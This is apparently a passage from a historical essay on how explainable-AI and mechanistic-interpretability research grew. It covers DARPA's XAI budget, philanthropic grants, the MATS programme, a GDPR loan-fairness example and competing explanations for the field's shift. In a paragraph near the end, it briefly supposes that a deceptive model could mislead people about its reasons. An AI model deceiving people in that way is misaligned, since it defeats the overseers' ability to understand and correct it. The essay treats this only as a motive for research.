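DARPA, which funds research for the US military, started its four-year Explainable AI programme in May 2017. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha describe 11 teams building explainable systems and another studying the psychology of explanation. The teams building systems could modify neural networks to learn more explainable features, build readable models, or fit a simpler model to a black box, as LIME does.

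The budget grew each year. DARPA spent $11.1 million in fiscal year 2017. DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019) lists $17.4 million for 2018, $18.8 million for 2019 and a request for $26.1 million for 2020. One contractor, Charles River Analytics, said its four-year contract was worth close to $8 million.

This money cannot explain the many papers on readable models in 2016, because the teams had not yet started. Gunning and Aha write that DARPA based its three strategies on promising research at the time, such as LIME, so here the funding followed the research. The money didn't keep readable models common either. Their share of WHI papers fell from 46% in 2016 to 12% in 2018, while the programme was growing.

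DARPA also funded some work on networks' internals. The Charles River team looked for how a network represented human-defined concepts, then included or removed those concepts and recorded how the network's behaviour changed. This method resembles that of later intervention papers, but the team wanted to turn the results into a narrative for the system's users, whereas circuit papers are usually written for other researchers.

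### Grants for mechanistic interpretability

Saphra and Wiegreffe report that charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, had given millions of dollars for mechanistic interpretability. They name Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), the Long-Term Future Fund and the Future of Life Institute.

Open Philanthropy publishes the amounts of many of its grants. The figures below come from its *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022), *Northeastern University* (2023), *MATS Research* (2024) and an undated notice about Nanda, and from Good Ventures' *Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group* (2024).

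| Recipient | Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several alignment projects | April 2022 | $14,459,002 | Alignment research on deep learning |
| Northeastern University | September 2023 | $116,072 | Mechanistic interpretability |
| MATS | June 2024 | $3,382,029 | Training in alignment, interpretability and governance |
| Atticus Geiger's research group | September 2024 | $737,000 over two years | Interpretability research, course materials and mentoring |
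| Neel Nanda | Undated | $70,000 | Independent interpretability research |

The three grants specifically for interpretability, to Northeastern, Geiger's group and Nanda, total $923,072, less than an eighth of the Charles River contract. This comparison understates the later funding, since part of the money from the two larger grants also paid for interpretability and other funders contributed. It also leaves out companies such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which pay their own interpretability researchers. Training Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope took more computation than most grants could buy.

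Some of the later money came from the US government rather than from people worried about AI risk. The National Science Foundation has funded NDIF, the shared service for experiments on large models. David Bau of Northeastern leads NDIF, so government and philanthropic money supported interpretability research at the same university.

One of these grants came too late to have drawn its recipient into the field. Geiger helped to introduce interchange interventions in 2020 and to organise the ICML workshop in July 2024, and his group received its grant two months after that workshop. The grant may have paid for later papers. The workshop itself offered little money. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop Happening at ICML 2024*, the organisers had $1,750 for best-paper prizes.

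Acknowledgements in workshop papers are an unreliable way to trace funding, because authors may leave out a salary, a fellowship or free computing time. In the history they presented at BlackboxNLP, Saphra and Wiegreffe thank colleagues for discussion and name no funder, although both list research institutions as employers. Even a complete list of funders wouldn't show whether an author would have chosen another subject without the funding.

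### The MATS training programme

MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars) pairs new researchers with experienced mentors. Saphra and Wiegreffe say it has been a key entry point to interpretability since 2021 for people from outside machine learning. According to MATS's *AI Interpretability* page, applicants to one of its streams needed no previous experience of mechanistic interpretability, machine learning or research, though all of these would help.

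In 2023, the MATS programme consisted of four weeks of remote training, eight weeks of research in Berkeley and an optional four-month extension. The programme grew quickly, according to MATS's *Summer 2023* and *Winter 2024* and its page for the following summer.

| Cohort | Participants | Mentors | Interpretability work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | 60 | 15 | About one-fifth of projects (mechanistic only) |
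| Winter 2023–24 | 63 | 20 | 52% of presentations (all interpretability) |
| Summer 2024 | About 90 | 40 | Share not published |

The 52% comes from *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* and covers interpretability in general, while the earlier figure of one-fifth covers only mechanistic interpretability, so the two are not directly comparable. A project on steering, for example, might count toward the 52% but not the one-fifth.

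Nobody has published what share of authors at the ICML 2024 workshop came from MATS, but a rough calculation suggests that its scholars could have led about 20% of the papers. *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* reports that MATS accepted 36 of the 50 scholars who applied for the extension. The extension ran from April to July, and scholars planned their work around milestones that included the workshop's 29 May deadline. If 52% of the 36 worked on interpretability and each led one accepted paper, they would account for 19 of the 93 papers. Scholars often write papers in pairs, which would lower the figure, while alumni of earlier cohorts would raise it.

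Even an exact share would not show how many of these people MATS had brought into the field. Its summer 2024 page lists a paper on evaluating sparse autoencoders by Adam Karvonen, Can Rager and their mentors. Rager had already co-written the attribution patching paper presented at NeurIPS in 2023, so that cohort, at least, did not bring Rager into the field.

Scholars usually had to secure their own funding for the extension, generally from the Long-Term Future Fund or Open Philanthropy. In the winter cohort, scholars saw funding as a bigger obstacle at the end of the programme than at the start. This suggests that more people wanted to do the work than funders would support, which would be hard to explain if grants had created the interest.

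### From reasons for a decision to the algorithm in a model

In 2016 researchers mostly wanted to explain decisions to the people who made them or were affected by them. At WHI that year, Goodman and Flaxman (2016) argued in *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"* that the GDPR, a new data protection law, would let people ask for an explanation of an automated decision about them, such as a refused loan. Companies had reason to take this seriously because fines could reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever was greater.

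Goodman and Flaxman proposed that an explanation should, at minimum, describe how the inputs relate to the prediction, so that someone could find out which features mattered most, or whether belonging to a minority made a loan less likely.

They also showed how a lender's software could treat a group unfairly even when that group behaves the same as others. In their simulation, 500 people each had a 95% chance of repaying a loan, whatever their race. The lender estimated this chance separately for white and non-white applicants, and approved a loan only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval was above 90%. Non-white applicants got no loans when they made up less than about 30% of the sample, because the estimate for a small group is less certain.

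The threshold can be checked by hand. The model they used, logistic regression, works with the logarithm of the odds. For a group of n people who repay 95% of the time, the lower end of the interval is about

ln(0.95/0.05) − 1.96/√(n × 0.95 × 0.05).

This has to exceed ln(0.90/0.10), or 2.20. The first term is 2.94, so n must be at least 145, which is 29% of 500. If a rejected applicant asked for a reason, the lender would have to say that it had too little data on people like them. A list of influential features would show that race mattered but not why.

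Lawyers disputed whether the right to an explanation existed. *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018) argues that the relevant article of the law mainly gives people a right to have a human review the decision. The word "explanation" appears only in a recital, a non-binding part of the preamble. The legal objection is strong, but Goodman and Flaxman thought in 2016 that companies might have to provide explanations.

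DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Frequently Asked Questions* (2016) describes the intended user as an expert in the task but not in machine learning, such as an intelligence analyst deciding which of a system's recommendations to follow up. The programme's teams had to test their explanations on people, comparing users who received full, partial or no explanations. They measured whether an explanation helped users predict the system's behaviour, do their task better and trust the system only when they should.

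By 2024 the reader was usually another researcher, and the thing to explain was the model itself.

| | Who wants the explanation | What would count as a good one |
|---|---|---|
| Goodman and Flaxman, 2016 | A person affected by a decision | An account of how the inputs relate to the prediction |
| DARPA, 2016 | An analyst or operator | One that helps the user judge when to rely on the system |
| ICML 2024 Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop | A researcher | The algorithm a network runs and the components that carry it out |

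The ICML organisers also invited position papers on questions such as "what is a feature?". The answer is clear for a loan model, whose features are the columns of a table, such as income and age. A language model takes words as input, but researchers look for features inside the model and have no agreed list to check them against. Eight years earlier, Goodman and Flaxman had asked "what hope is there of explaining the weights" of a deep network, which is roughly what researchers at the workshop were trying to do.

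Safety had become a common reason for interpretability research. The New England Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop Series opened its 2024 panels with a discussion of how the field could help keep AI safe and beneficial. In *Request for Proposals, AI Interpretability (2026)*, the funder Schmidt Sciences offers $300,000 to $1 million per project for methods that detect and reduce deceptive behaviour. A model that deceives people could also mislead them about why it acts as it does, so researchers have a particular reason to study its internal workings.

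### Saliency maps, language models or AI risk?

Distrust of saliency maps influenced the people who started circuit research, and Olah chose the name partly for that reason, but it doesn't explain the later growth well. Research on internals grew more for language than for images. If distrust had been the main cause, it should have grown most for images, where saliency was the standard method and where researchers had run the experiments that cast doubt on it. Language researchers had never depended on saliency as much, and input attribution made up only 18% of papers at the first BlackboxNLP. Mechanistic researchers also returned to gradients later for attribution patching, so they can't have objected to gradients themselves.

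The success of language models explains what researchers studied much better than it explains how they studied it. It influenced researchers whatever their motives, and the share of language-model papers rose at the main conferences as well as at the workshops. It also helps explain the new questions, because one general-purpose model does thousands of tasks, and explaining answers one at a time would never cover them all. But interventions were still rare in 2021, when most BlackboxNLP papers already studied transformers. Researchers could also study language models in other ways, such as asking the models to explain themselves, which was the fastest-growing approach in language research as a whole.

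Concern about AI risk is a better explanation for the interest in internals. The organisers of the 2025 vision workshop at CVPR gave a version of this explanation in their proposal on Manifund, a site where projects seek funding. They wrote that most interpretability research was shifting to language models, and suggested that this was because language research had close ties to safety and companies routinely dealt with safety problems when building large language models. They were explaining why their own subject had fallen behind, so they had no obvious reason to favour language research. Still, this is an opinion from people in the field, and it combines concern about risk with the success of the models that caused that concern.

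BlackboxNLP helps separate the effect of new researchers arriving from that of established researchers changing their methods, because its authors came mainly from the older language community. Eleven of its 35 papers in 2024 were mainly about interventions, circuits or sparse autoencoders. At least four of these, on sentiment, copy suppression, attribution patching and Gemma Scope, came from researchers with clear ties to the newer community. Without those four, the share would be 7 of 31, or 23%, compared with 2% in 2021. Some of the other seven papers may also have had authors from the newer community, but unless nearly all of them did, established language researchers were changing their methods too.

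Those researchers may have been responding to the newcomers' ideas, to better software or to their own earlier work. The first patching studies of language models, in 2020, were about gender bias and logical reasoning, so researchers could have reasons to intervene on a model's internals without believing that AI might threaten humanity.

Concern about AI risk brought many new researchers to interpretability, but they also had to believe that looking inside models was a promising way to address that risk. Some people in the alignment community doubted that mechanistic work would reduce it, and many researchers worked on other approaches. In summer 2023, about a third of MATS projects were on evaluations and demonstrations of what models can do, compared with a fifth on mechanistic interpretability.

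Another problem with measuring the newcomers' influence is that Saphra and Wiegreffe assign a paper to the mechanistic community if its lead authors entered the field through that community or the associated alignment community. The link between mechanistic interpretability and concern about risk is therefore partly true by definition. A survey asking authors why they chose their subject would be better evidence.

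### When funders and researchers share a motive

It is hardest to tell whether funding changed a researcher's questions when the funder and the researcher have the same worry. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* for technical safety research says the programme exists because AI could be misaligned. *Open Philanthropy Technical AI Safety RFP* puts the planned spending at roughly $40 million over five months, across 21 research areas. The grant and the resulting paper would look the same whether the applicant changed subject to get the money or had held the same view for years and only now found funding.

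MATS makes the possible causes harder to separate because it provides several at once. A scholar gets a mentor, a research question, colleagues and often an introduction to funders within a few months. If the scholar then submits a paper on sparse autoencoders, any of these could have been the main reason for the choice of topic.

To test whether funding keeps researchers in interpretability, a funder could choose at random among applicants of similar quality, then follow both those who received grants and those who did not. This would be fairer than comparing how many of the 36 scholars MATS accepted for its 2024 extension, and of the 14 it turned down, were still working on interpretability a year later. MATS selected people partly for their mentors' endorsements, research plans and success in finding funding, so the accepted scholars were probably more likely to continue anyway.
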